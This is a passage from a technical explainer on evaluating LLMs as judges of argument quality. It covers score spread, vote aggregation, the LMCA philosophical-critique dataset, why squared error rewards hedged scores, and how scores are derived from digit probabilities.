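Ties lower tau-c as well. The hypothetical judge in the previous section would have a tau-c of only 0.75 against finely graded human averages, even if it never put two texts in the wrong order. A small model's low tau-c may therefore come partly from bunched scores.

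The human raters agreed with one another only weakly, with an average kappa of 0.24. Several judges matched that figure, and Qwen-72B exceeded it. Replacing one person with Qwen-72B therefore did not reduce agreement with another person, although Qwen-72B may still have used the scale differently from people.

### Are the judges decisive, or are the human averages smooth?

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest two reasons for the wider gaps. Stronger judges may be more decisive and so exaggerate the difference between strong and weak sources. Alternatively, averaging many human ratings may smooth out extremes and individual biases, while each LLM judge's scores are not averaged with those of other judges.

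Smoothing can explain part of the difference in spread between individual speeches. If the human kappa of 0.24 is roughly the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from the speeches, the formula for averaged ratings gives

SD of 15-rating averages ÷ SD of single ratings = √(0.24 + 0.76 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.54

A judge whose scores were exactly as spread out as one person's would then look almost twice as spread out as the human averages.

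But smoothing cannot explain the low scores for GPT-2 speeches, because the human mean for a source is the same whether the ratings are first averaged speech by speech or all at once. Individual bias is also a poor explanation, since the strong judges from several companies all tended to score the automated speeches below the human average. If each judge resembled one human rater with personal quirks, some would have scored them above it. Combining the 15 strongest judges gave a tau-c of 0.66, no better than GPT-4.1 alone, which also suggests that they share many errors.

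Careless rating by humans doesn't explain an average near 3.5 either. Ratings picked at random from 1 to 5 average 3, so mixing them with careful ratings of about 1.5 would give an average between 1.5 and 3. Many of the raters must have been more lenient toward these speeches than Qwen-72B was.

Decisiveness fits the data better, although it mostly restates the result. If a judge only stretched the human scale, its average ratings for the sources would fall on a straight line when plotted against the human averages. For Qwen-72B, the two sets of averages correlate at 0.87, so a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variance in its averages. The rest comes from disagreement with the human raters about which sources are better and by how much.

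The judges' written explanations give some idea of what they penalised. Sternlicht and colleagues grouped the explanations from another strong judge, Llama-3.3-70B, into recurring points. Its most common criticisms were that a speech lacked a focused argument or persuasive reasoning, or was confusing. Sources with lower scores drew a larger share of criticism. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score, but these criticisms do fit the GPT-2 speech on fuel tax.

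Which scores are better depends on the purpose. Qwen-72B's scores separate the sources too much to be the best predictions of the human averages, because squared error is lowest at a spread ratio of 1 or less. But a score of 1.5 is easier to defend than 3.5 as an assessment of an incoherent speech.

### Speeches written by GPT-4.1

Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches, two per topic, and scored them with the best judge from each of five model families. All five judges gave these speeches a higher average score than the human experts' speeches, so the low scores for the other automated speeches did not come from a general bias against machine-written text.

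No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the result has not been checked against human ratings. The judges' rankings had agreed well with people's on speeches from 2020 or earlier, none of which came from a modern language model. The comparison also favours GPT-4.1 in style, because its speeches have paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches are transcripts of people talking. One of the five judges, GPT-4.1-mini, might also favour text from its own model family.

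The five judges' agreement is weaker support than it looks. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of debates in which language models draw on retrieved documents, found that frontier LLM judges often agree strongly with one another, partly because of their model family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official evaluation scores.

*This House Debates AI* (2026) compared a language model with human experts in Oxford-style debates, where the two sides answer each other. Human raters generally scored the model higher than the experts on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most aspects of substance, including convincingness and evidence. If the same holds for opening speeches, the judges' preference for GPT-4.1 may be largely due to presentation.

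### How combining votes changes the human distribution

The rule for combining human ratings can change the number of peaks in their distribution. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments of 35 to 210 characters on 71 controversial topics. Ten crowd workers judged each argument by answering yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion. The yes-or-no format was meant to avoid differences in how people use a rating scale.

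They then turned the ten votes into a score from 0 to 1 in two ways. The first is a weighted average:

score = total reliability of those who voted yes ÷ total reliability of all who voted

An annotator's reliability is their average kappa with other annotators who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. The second method uses MACE, a statistical model that estimates how trustworthy each annotator is and calculates the probability that the true answer is yes.

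A simplified version shows why the two methods give different shapes. Suppose that each annotator independently gives the true answer 70% of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely before any votes are counted. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds of a true yes by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, and each no vote divides them by the same amount.

| Yes votes out of 10 | Average | Probability that the true answer is yes |
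|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

A seven-to-three vote produces a weighted average that reflects a mild majority, but a MACE probability near certainty. In the real data, the distribution of weighted averages had a single peak near 1 and fell almost linearly toward 0, while the MACE probabilities formed a U shape, with most scores near 0 or 1. Among pairs of arguments on the same side of the same topic, 19.5% differed by more than 0.75 on the MACE scale, compared with less than 1% on the weighted average.

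A judge whose scores have one peak would therefore appear accurate when compared with the weighted averages but very inaccurate when compared with the MACE probabilities. MACE assumes that each argument has a true yes-or-no answer, and its scores express confidence in that answer. The two peaks in its distribution therefore don't show that arguments come in two kinds, good and bad.

Gretz and colleagues tested MACE and the weighted average against new pairwise judgments, and neither was clearly better. In pairs where the two methods ranked the arguments differently and annotators largely agreed with each other, the annotators chose the argument MACE scored higher 55% of the time. But when two arguments' scores differed by more than 0.75, the annotators' choice matched the weighted average every time and MACE only 88% of the time. Gretz and colleagues lean toward the weighted average because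 it gives a gradual scale. A fine-tuned language model predicted both kinds of score about equally well, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.53, so predictive accuracy doesn't show which score distribution is right.

Both kinds of score are also noisy. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten votes into two random sets of five, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.42. The Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how reliability grows with the number of ratings, puts the reliability of the full ten votes at

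2 × 0.42 ÷ (1 + 0.42) ≈ 0.59

Even a judge whose scores exactly matched the average annotator's opinion would then correlate with the published scores at only about √0.59, or 0.77. Researchers can try other ways of combining the votes only if the individual votes are available. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets, found individual votes in only 24.

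### LLM judges on short arguments

An early comparison, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024), found that a judge's score distribution can depend on both the model and the prompt. It used 320 short arguments from the Dagstuhl-15512 dataset. Three experts had rated each argument as low, medium or high on 15 aspects of quality. The researchers added ratings from students and from two models now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

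Human ratings were spread almost evenly over low, medium and high, though students gave more high ratings than experts. GPT-3.5's scores clustered at medium when the prompt contained the experts' definitions, and it gave more high ratings when the prompt contained the simplified definitions written for students. PaLM 2's distribution resembled the human one, but it covers a somewhat different set of texts because the model gave no score in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policies blocked offensive or graphic arguments.

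Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also report that adding PaLM 2's ratings improved agreement among the annotators. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 for the three experts alone, 0.37 with one PaLM 2 run added, and 0.50 with five. But repeated PaLM 2 runs with that prompt had an alpha of 0.98 with one another, so adding more of them raises the overall alpha even if the model agrees no better with the experts.

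*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compares score distributions derived from pairwise choices. It uses 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from the Webis-ArgQuality-20 dataset. Crowd workers had picked the better argument, or declared a tie, in 13,952 pairs, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Twelve open-weight language models judged the same pairs. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each argument.

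The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B with three human-labelled examples in its prompt, had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the human scores. Its score distribution was slightly more right-skewed than the human one, with a longer tail of high scores.

The comparison cannot show whether Llama-70B was narrower or wider than people, because the reported errors imply that both sets of scores were standardised. If two sets have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the error formula of the previous section reduces to

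root mean squared error = √(2 × (1 − *r*))

For logical quality, *r* was 0.474, which gives an error of 1.026, matching the reported value. The spread ratio is therefore 1 by construction, and only the shapes of the distributions can differ.

Some of the difference in shape may come from noise in the human judgments. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, and each argument appeared in about 22 pairs, so a few unusual choices can move its score. Llama-70B's answer for each pair was the same in all three runs, so run-to-run noise did not affect its scores.

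Ocampo and colleagues describe Llama-70B's agreement with people on individual pairs as moderate, with a kappa of 0.493. That figure is hard to accept as an ordinary kappa because they also report 0.286 for random answers and 0.414 to 0.442, depending on the kind of quality, for always choosing the first argument. An ordinary kappa should be about 0 for random answers and exactly 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer.

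The raw agreement rates are more informative. Llama-70B matched the human choice in 52.9% of pairs, compared with 46.9% for always choosing the first argument and 35.8% for random answers. Its ordinary kappa would be about 0.22 if it chose the first argument, the second argument and a tie each about as often as people did.

A model can also agree with people on many pairs and still produce a useless ranking. Mistral-22B matched the human choice in about 43% of pairs, but its scores correlated slightly negatively with the human ones. It chose the second argument too often, regardless of which argument came second. People preferred the second argument in about 40% of pairs, so this bias produced many matches without separating good arguments from bad ones.

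## Expert-rated philosophical critiques and why uncertain judges give middling scores

Crowd workers rated the debate speeches and short arguments, and they often disagreed. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) instead uses a few experts who spend much longer on each text. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built it for conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will, which have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025). They think people can judge arguments on such questions more easily than conclusions, especially if they know what an argument is replying to. For example, an objection about infinite utilities is a fair reply to a general defence of utilitarianism but nearly irrelevant to one that covers only finite cases.

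### What the experts rated

Each item pairs a position text, which can be one line or a long essay, with a critique meant to refute it. Topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The paper covers 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote 478 of the critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

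The experts give each critique seven ratings from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can tell what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
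| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality times strength measures how much the critique refutes the position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would imply Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X lowers that to 50%, a loss of one third, so a perfect refutation of X has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1, for a product of 1/3. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall rating.

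An overall rating of 0.5 therefore means that the critique either poses a significant problem for the position or refutes it but has other major flaws. One critique of approval voting argued that voters would still have to think strategically. Four experts rated it between 0.27 and 0.35 because they saw a real but limited problem. An uncertain judge could also give 0.3 to a critique that is probably worthless but might be excellent, and the score alone would not show which case applies.

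Under the rubric, raters should give a very low score to a critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. A judge that hedged by averaging over the two readings would instead give about 0.5.

The human distribution in LMCA largely reflects the ratings of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and all but 16 of the later 1,461. Critiques have about 1.5 ratings on average (2,140 in total), so averaging narrows the human spread much less than it did for the debate speeches, which had 15 raters.

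### A bad critique that Claude Opus 4 scored 0.9

One position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise only reports a belief, so anyone can accept the premise without accepting that Bertie has a duty. Another critique is that the second premise is itself partly a moral claim, because it has to cover Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs for the argument to work. The same experts gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

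Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9. It described the first premise as smuggling in moral content and rated the critique fully correct. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but they consider it fairly typical for a failure to involve reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

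This mistake is the reverse of bunching, because Opus 4 used the top of the scale when it should have used the bottom. The dataset may contain more such cases than a random sample of critiques would, because the researchers were looking for difficult items. They had their best LLM judges score many machine-written critiques, then added some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, whether or not those ratings were right.

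### How far the experts agreed

To check the ratings, four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated 43 and 23 of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only in response to a reason, not just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured the remaining differences with their custom loss, a weighted average of the absolute differences on the various ratings. The experts' ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average before discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model in the paper, were 0.169 away.

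That comparison favours the experts, since each expert's ratings were part of the final average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Measured against Cooper's first ratings, Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 and GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208, a smaller gap than in the previous comparison.

Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements between experts to 0.3 or less, but three remained large. One was about what a text meant, and another was about how strong an appeal to intuition was. The third was about a critique of a plan to use quotas to mix ethnic groups in every district. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts disagreed over whether anyone proposing the plan would already have taken that into account, and four of them rated the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

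Experts resolved disagreements more easily near the ends of the scale. When two experts rated a critique's strength at 0.01 and 0.1, discussion usually uncovered a clear consideration or a difference in interpretation to explain the difference. For ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no concrete reason for a gap of almost 0.3. A judge's small errors in the middle of the scale are therefore weaker evidence against it than errors of the same size near 0 or 1.

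### Why squared error rewards middling scores

Cooper and colleagues give a simple argument against scoring judges by mean squared error. Suppose that experts rate every critique either 0 or 1 and that a judge can tell which with 80% accuracy. The judge can report its guess as a plain 0 or 1, or it can hedge:

| Judge's two scores | Squared error when right | Squared error when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
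| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.17 and 0.83 | 0.029 | 0.689 | 0.161 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Hedging lowers the judge's error by a fifth without making it any better at telling good critiques from bad. Cooper and colleagues use scores of 0.17 and 0.83 in their example, but the error is lowest at exactly 0.2 and 0.8, the probabilities that the critique is good. An expert can see which critiques the judge rates as good equally well from the hedged or unhedged scores.

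### The best spread for an imperfect judge

For ratings of any kind, as explained earlier, squared error is lowest when the means match and the spread ratio equals the correlation *r*. Rearranging the formula for squared error also gives the error that remains:

mean squared error = (mean gap)² + (SD(judge) − *r* · SD(human))² + (1 − *r*²) · SD(human)²

At the best mean and spread, the first two terms are zero and only the third is left.

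An ideal judge reaches this ratio without aiming for it. Given what it knows about a critique, the expected squared error of a score *s* is

variance of the possible human ratings + (*s* − their mean)²

so the best score is the mean human rating for critiques that look like this one. If the judge follows that rule, the critiques that it scores 0.7 have an average human rating of 0.7, and likewise for every other score. Its errors are then unrelated to its scores, which makes the covariance between judge and human scores equal to the variance of the judge's scores. Dividing both by SD(judge) · SD(human) gives

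*r* = SD(judge) ÷ SD(human)

The 80% judge fits this formula. If half the critiques are good, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the spread ratio is 0.6. The correlation is also 0.6, whichever pair of scores the judge uses.

The median ratio of 0.62 among the judges of American school essays would thus be ideal for a judge with a correlation of 0.62, but too low for one with a correlation of 0.8. The ratio and the correlation can also match by accident in a judge whose scores are all too high, so the means need checking as well.

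### How good and bad critiques can produce a single peak

An uncertain judge's distribution can also differ in shape from the human one. Suppose that half of all critiques are good, with a human rating of 1, and half are bad, with a rating of 0. The human distribution then has two peaks and nothing in between. The judge sees only a noisy sign of quality, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The centres of the two curves are *d* standard deviations apart. If *x* is the sign's distance from the midpoint between them, the probability that the critique is good is

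P(good) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d* · *x*))

This probability is the ideal score under squared error. The table gives the resulting distributions for two values of *d*.

| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 0.2 | 11% | 33% |
| Scores from 0.2 to 0.4 | 25% | 12% |
| Scores from 0.4 to 0.6 | 28% | 10% |
| Scores from 0.6 to 0.8 | 25% | 12% |
| Scores from 0.8 to 1 | 11% | 33% |
| Correlation and spread ratio | 0.45 | 0.74 |

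When the curves are one standard deviation apart, the ideal judge's scores have a single peak at 0.5, where there are no human ratings. At two standard deviations apart, the scores have two peaks, near 0 and 1.

The point at which the single peak splits can be calculated. If *L* = *d* · *x* is the log-odds that the critique is good, the density of the scores is proportional to

exp(−*L*² ÷ 2*d*²) × cosh(*L* ÷ 2)³

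The first factor is largest at a score of 0.5, where *L* = 0. The second, which uses the hyperbolic cosine, grows as the score approaches 0 or 1. Near *L* = 0, the logarithm of the whole expression changes by (3/8 − 1/(2*d*²)) · *L*². The expression therefore peaks at 0.5 when *d*² is below 4/3, or *d* is below about 1.15. A judge with *d* at that threshold would be right 72% of the time if forced to choose between good and bad.

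Judge scores can therefore have a single peak even when the texts are of two clearly separate kinds, and the reason may only be that the judge has trouble telling them apart. The example is simpler than LMCA, where many ratings fall between 0 and 1 and the average is a little over 0.3, but the same reasoning applies to any judge with weak evidence.

### Uncertainty or a repeated guess

A judge that ignores the critique can produce scores in an equally narrow range. The next table compares the ideal judges with two uninformed ones on the same good and bad critiques.

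| Judge | Spread ratio | *r* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, *d* = 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.112 |
| Ideal, *d* = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.199 |
| 0.5 for every critique | 0 | undefined | 0.250 |
| Scores of the *d* = 1 judge, shuffled | 0.45 | 0 on average | 0.301 on average |

The judge that always gives 0.5 scores every critique at its prior, the quality expected of a critique before reading it. The shuffled judge adds random variation to that prior. Its scores have exactly the same distribution as those of the ideal judge with *d* = 1, so a histogram cannot distinguish the two judges.

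Comparing each score with the human ratings shows whether a judge's narrow range of scores is justified. Of the critiques that the ideal judge scores at about 0.7, 70% are good. For the shuffled judge, the figure is 50%, the same as at every other score. If a judge's scores don't predict the human ratings, the judge is merely repeating a guess about critiques in general.

### Why few models beat a constant guess

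In the 2025 paper, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average. Even a weak positive correlation with the human ratings is enough to beat that constant guess if the scores have the ideal average and spread, because their squared error is then 1 − *r*² times the variance of the human ratings, while the constant guess's error is the whole variance. Most of the models must therefore have scored too high or too low on average, spread their scores too widely for their accuracy, or had no useful correlation.

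A judge can have a larger error than a constant guess solely because its scores are too spread out for how well they correlate with human ratings. If its scores have the same mean and spread as the human ratings, its mean squared error is 2 · (1 − *r*) times the human variance, where *r* is the correlation. This is larger than the error from always guessing the human mean whenever *r* is below 0.5.

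A constant guess is harder to beat when the average rating is low. Suppose ratings are still 0 or 1 but only 30% of critiques are good. Always answering 0.3 then gives a mean squared error of 0.21. A judge that answers 0 or 1 and correctly classifies 80% of both good and bad critiques does only slightly better, with an error of 0.20. It could reduce its error to 0.14 by answering 0.63 for critiques it considers good and 0.10 for those it considers bad. The upper score falls from 0.8 because bad critiques are now more common, so a larger share of the critiques the judge considers good are actually bad.

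An error in a judge's average score can do even more damage. Cooper and colleagues mention a model that predicts an average rating of 0.6 when the human average is 0.3. Ratings between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.3 cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46, so the gap of 0.3 is at least 0.65 standard deviations of the human ratings. Even with the spread that minimizes its squared error, such a judge needs a correlation above 0.65 with the human ratings to beat the constant guess.

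Some judges do overrate bad critiques by this much. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tunes a judge on LMCA, but first tests the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B without that training. The untrained model scored 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It gave an average of 0.72 to the 58 written by models and 0.62 to the 42 written by people. Those averages imply a mean squared error of at least 0.33, whereas scoring every critique 0.3 would have given an error of at most 0.09. Some of the excess on model-written critiques may be due to how the researchers selected them.

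Cooper and colleagues doubt that squared error measures what matters. They care more about whether a model ranks critiques correctly than about whether it knows that critiques in this dataset average 0.3, which they don't consider a skill. They suggest that the models may first need to be recalibrated so that their scores are distributed like the human ones. But they also want to use judges to find out whether a model can write a very strong critique, which requires a judge's 0.9 to mean roughly the same as an expert's.

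### A loss for ranking and a loss for each score

The paper therefore uses two other measures. The first, the weighted pairwise ranking error, takes every pair of critiques of the same position. The loss for a pair is

- 0 if the judge and the expert prefer the same critique;
- the difference between the expert's two overall ratings if they prefer different ones;
- half that difference if the judge gives both critiques the same score.

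If the expert rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, ranking them in the wrong order gives a loss of only 0.02. Cooper and colleagues average the losses over the pairs for each position, then over positions.

The weights matter when a position has many weak critiques. Suppose nine critiques are rated between 0 and 0.05 and one is rated 1. One judge ranks the strong critique first but orders the rest at random, and another orders the weak ones perfectly but ranks the strong one last. Without weights, the first judge has the higher error, 0.40 against 0.20, because 36 of the 45 pairs contain only weak critiques. With weights, the first judge's error is at most 0.02 and the second's is at least 0.19.

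This measure ignores where scores fall on the scale and how spread out they are. A judge that put every score between 0.50 and 0.51 would have zero error if it ranked the critiques correctly, though any ties would count against it. The measure also ignores the other six ratings and the 163 of the paper's 442 positions that had only one critique.

The second measure is the custom loss from the rater test. It scores each critique separately by adding weighted absolute differences between the judge's and the expert's ratings:

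custom loss = 0.5 · overall + 0.2 · (centrality × strength) + 0.1 · clarity + 0.1 · correctness + 0.05 · dead weight + 0.05 · single issue

Each name here stands for the difference on that rating. Centrality and strength are counted only as a product because raters often divide the credit between them differently. On the approval voting critique, for example, the experts' strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, though their overall ratings nearly agreed. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with half the weight, because the other ratings mean little when a critique is unintelligible.

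Opus 4 rated the Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 too high on both overall and the product, and 1 too high on correctness. Its custom loss against Emery Cooper's ratings was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with its average of 0.242 over the dataset.

The custom loss does depend on placement and spread, and it can rank models differently from the ranking error. Lower is better in both columns:

| Judge | Weighted ranking error | Custom loss |
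|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random scores | 0.173 | not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques more accurately than GPT-5 nano but had a clearly higher custom loss. A likely reason is that it placed its scores poorly on the scale, although the custom loss also includes ratings that the ranking error leaves out. GPT-4.1 nano ranked critiques no better than chance.

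The custom loss does not depend on which critiques the judge confuses with each other, and unlike squared error, it does not reward hedging. If ratings are 0 or 1 and the judge picks the right one 80% of the time, answering 0 or 1 gives an average absolute error of 0.20, while hedging with 0.2 or 0.8 gives 0.32. Absolute error is lowest at the median of the possible ratings, which here is always 0 or 1. For the two groups of critiques one standard deviation apart, the best judge's scores would therefore have two peaks under absolute error but one under squared error, given the same evidence.

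### The Conceptual Reasoning Index and the ceiling of 0.85

Cooper and colleagues launched the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026 as a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with Anthropic. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should never assign a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. DTBench is a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

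According to the research group Epoch AI, the index scores a model on LMCA as 100 times the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Like the ranking error, the correlation doesn't depend on where the model's scores are centered or how widely they are spread, but it also compares critiques of different positions, so it can use positions with only one critique.

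Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall index score at launch, at 73.6. Full marks on the other two tests would contribute only 40 points, so its LMCA correlation must have been at least 0.56 ((73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56 out of 100). The best LMCA scores were still well below the estimated ceiling of about 0.85, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the test to start saturating about a year later.

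Ranking errors have also fallen. In a small evaluation, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports errors of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.100 for the untrained Qwen 3.6-27B, with both models reasoning before they answered. GPT-5's error of 0.080 in the 2025 paper is only roughly comparable because the test sets differ.

The ceiling is below 1 because the expert ratings are noisy, and Cooper and colleagues estimated it from how much the experts agreed with one another. If a perfect judge returned the average rating experts would give, its scores would have a correlation of 0.85 with the recorded ratings, so the best spread ratio is also 0.85. About 28% of the variance in the recorded ratings (1 − 0.85²) would be noise that no judge should try to reproduce.

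## Reading a score from a judge's probabilities over digits

Before a language model judge produces a score, it computes a probability for every possible score, called its digit distribution. This distribution can show whether a score of 0.5 means that the judge rates a critique as middling or that its probability is divided between high and low scores. The rule that turns the distribution into a single number affects how often texts tie and how widely the scores spread.

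### From probabilities to a score

Suppose that a prompt ends by asking for a score from 1 to 9. The model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher keeps only the logits of the nine digits and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(digit) = exp(logit of that digit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the nine digits

This method works only if the score comes at a known position. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) trains a judge to reason before it scores and to end its reasoning with the same phrase every time, so that the next token is the score. Scales that go up to 10 are also a problem because some models write 10 as two tokens, so the probability of "1" covers both 1 and 10.

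Here are the digit distributions for two invented texts:

| Digit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10% | 25% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| Text B | 0% | 5% | 55% | 35% | 5% |

Four rules for taking a score from them are in common use:

| Rule | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely digit | 7 | 7 |
| One random sample | 5 to 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Average of 20 samples | about 6.8, give or take 0.22 | about 7.4, give or take 0.15 |
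| Expected value | 6.80 | 7.40 |

The texts tie at 7 under the first rule, although the judge leans toward 6 for text A and toward 8 for text B. A single random sample puts B ahead 52.5% of the time, ties the texts 31.5% of the time and puts A ahead 16% of the time. Averaging 20 samples per text puts A ahead only about 1% of the time. The expected value is the sum of each digit multiplied by its probability. It equals the number that the average of many samples would approach, but requires no sampling.

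Chiang and colleagues explain that choosing the most likely digit minimises the chance of missing the correct score, while taking the expected value minimises the expected squared error. Both statements assume that the judge's probabilities are accurate.

The expected value, unlike the most likely digit, therefore includes the hedging described in the previous section. When the judge can barely tell good critiques from bad ones, the expected values can form a single peak in the middle of the scale while the most likely digits all fall at the two ends.

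The rules also give different spreads:

variance of sampled scores = variance of the expected values + average variance within a digit distribution

For texts A and B, the variance of sampled scores is 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79. The standard deviation is 0.89 for sampled scores and 0.30 for expected values. A researcher who samples one score per text will therefore report a higher spread ratio than one who takes expected values from the same judge, but the extra spread is sampling noise.

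Rounding the expected value can undo its benefit. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes the expected value over the digits 1 to 5 and rounds it to the nearest whole number. The same rounding would make texts A and B tie at 7 again.

### How much the expected value helps

Probability-weighted scores for LLM judges go back to *G-EVAL* by Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023). They noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated a judge's scores, and that judges usually answered in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. They used the expected value of the score to address both problems.

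OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores per text and averaged them. An average of 20 whole-number scores can only change in steps of 0.05, and the samples often miss digits with a probability of only a few per cent. On the SummEval summaries, weighting scores by their probability raised the average Spearman rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this fall to the many ties among whole-number scores, which they think inflate the unweighted figure.

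Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the idea more widely. Their judges included GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and their datasets included RewardBench and MT-Bench, where the task is to identify the better response. Whether the judges scored one text, compared two or ranked several, the mean of the judge's distribution consistently did better than its most likely value. This is partly because two texts can easily tie on their most likely digit but almost never have the same mean.

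Wang and colleagues also tried risk-averse rules, which lower a text's score if the judge assigns some probability to its being bad. One rule takes the first percentile of the distribution, a score near its lower end. Another, the risk-averse mean, lowers the expected value according to how far the distribution extends below it. Text C, a third invented example, shows the effect. The judge gives it a 15% chance of a 3, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 25% chance of a 9, as might happen with an answer that reads well but may contain a serious error. The last column shows the expected value minus the lower semideviation, which is like a standard deviation but counts only the scores below the mean.

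| Text | Most likely digit | Expected value | First percentile | Expected value minus lower semideviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 7.40 | 6 | 6.97 |
| C | 8 | 7.50 | 3 | 5.76 |

The first two rules favour C, and the risk-averse rules favour B. Wang and colleagues found that risk aversion often improved a judge's accuracy, plausibly because a small probability on a very low score reflects a flaw that the judge has partly detected. But scoring by the first percentile brings back ties, because the result is again a whole digit.

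If a judge's probabilities are uninformative, no rule for converting them into a score can fix that. When Chiang and colleagues took expected values from Mistral-7B without training it as a judge, the scores had an average correlation of 0.247 with the reference scores on four datasets. Training the model to bring its expected values close to the correct scores raised the average correlation to 0.623.

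The digits may also omit information in the model's internal activations. Haldar and colleagues recorded these activations in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 just before the score and trained simple models, called probes, to predict expert ratings from them. On 320 SummEval summaries, probes using a few dozen features of the activations agreed with the experts better than the judge's rounded score did in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion. The gap was largest for fluency, where Krippendorff's alpha with the experts was −0.419 for Gemma's scores and 0.558 for the probe.

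Part of that gap is probably due to where the judges' scores fall on the scale. The instructions required text without formatting problems, and the summaries were all in lower case, so the judges may have marked down summaries that the experts considered fluent. A probe trained on expert ratings can learn to correct this. When Haldar and colleagues trained on the judge's own output in the same way, the results improved but were still worse than those of the probes on the activations.

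### A judge trained on expert ratings of critiques

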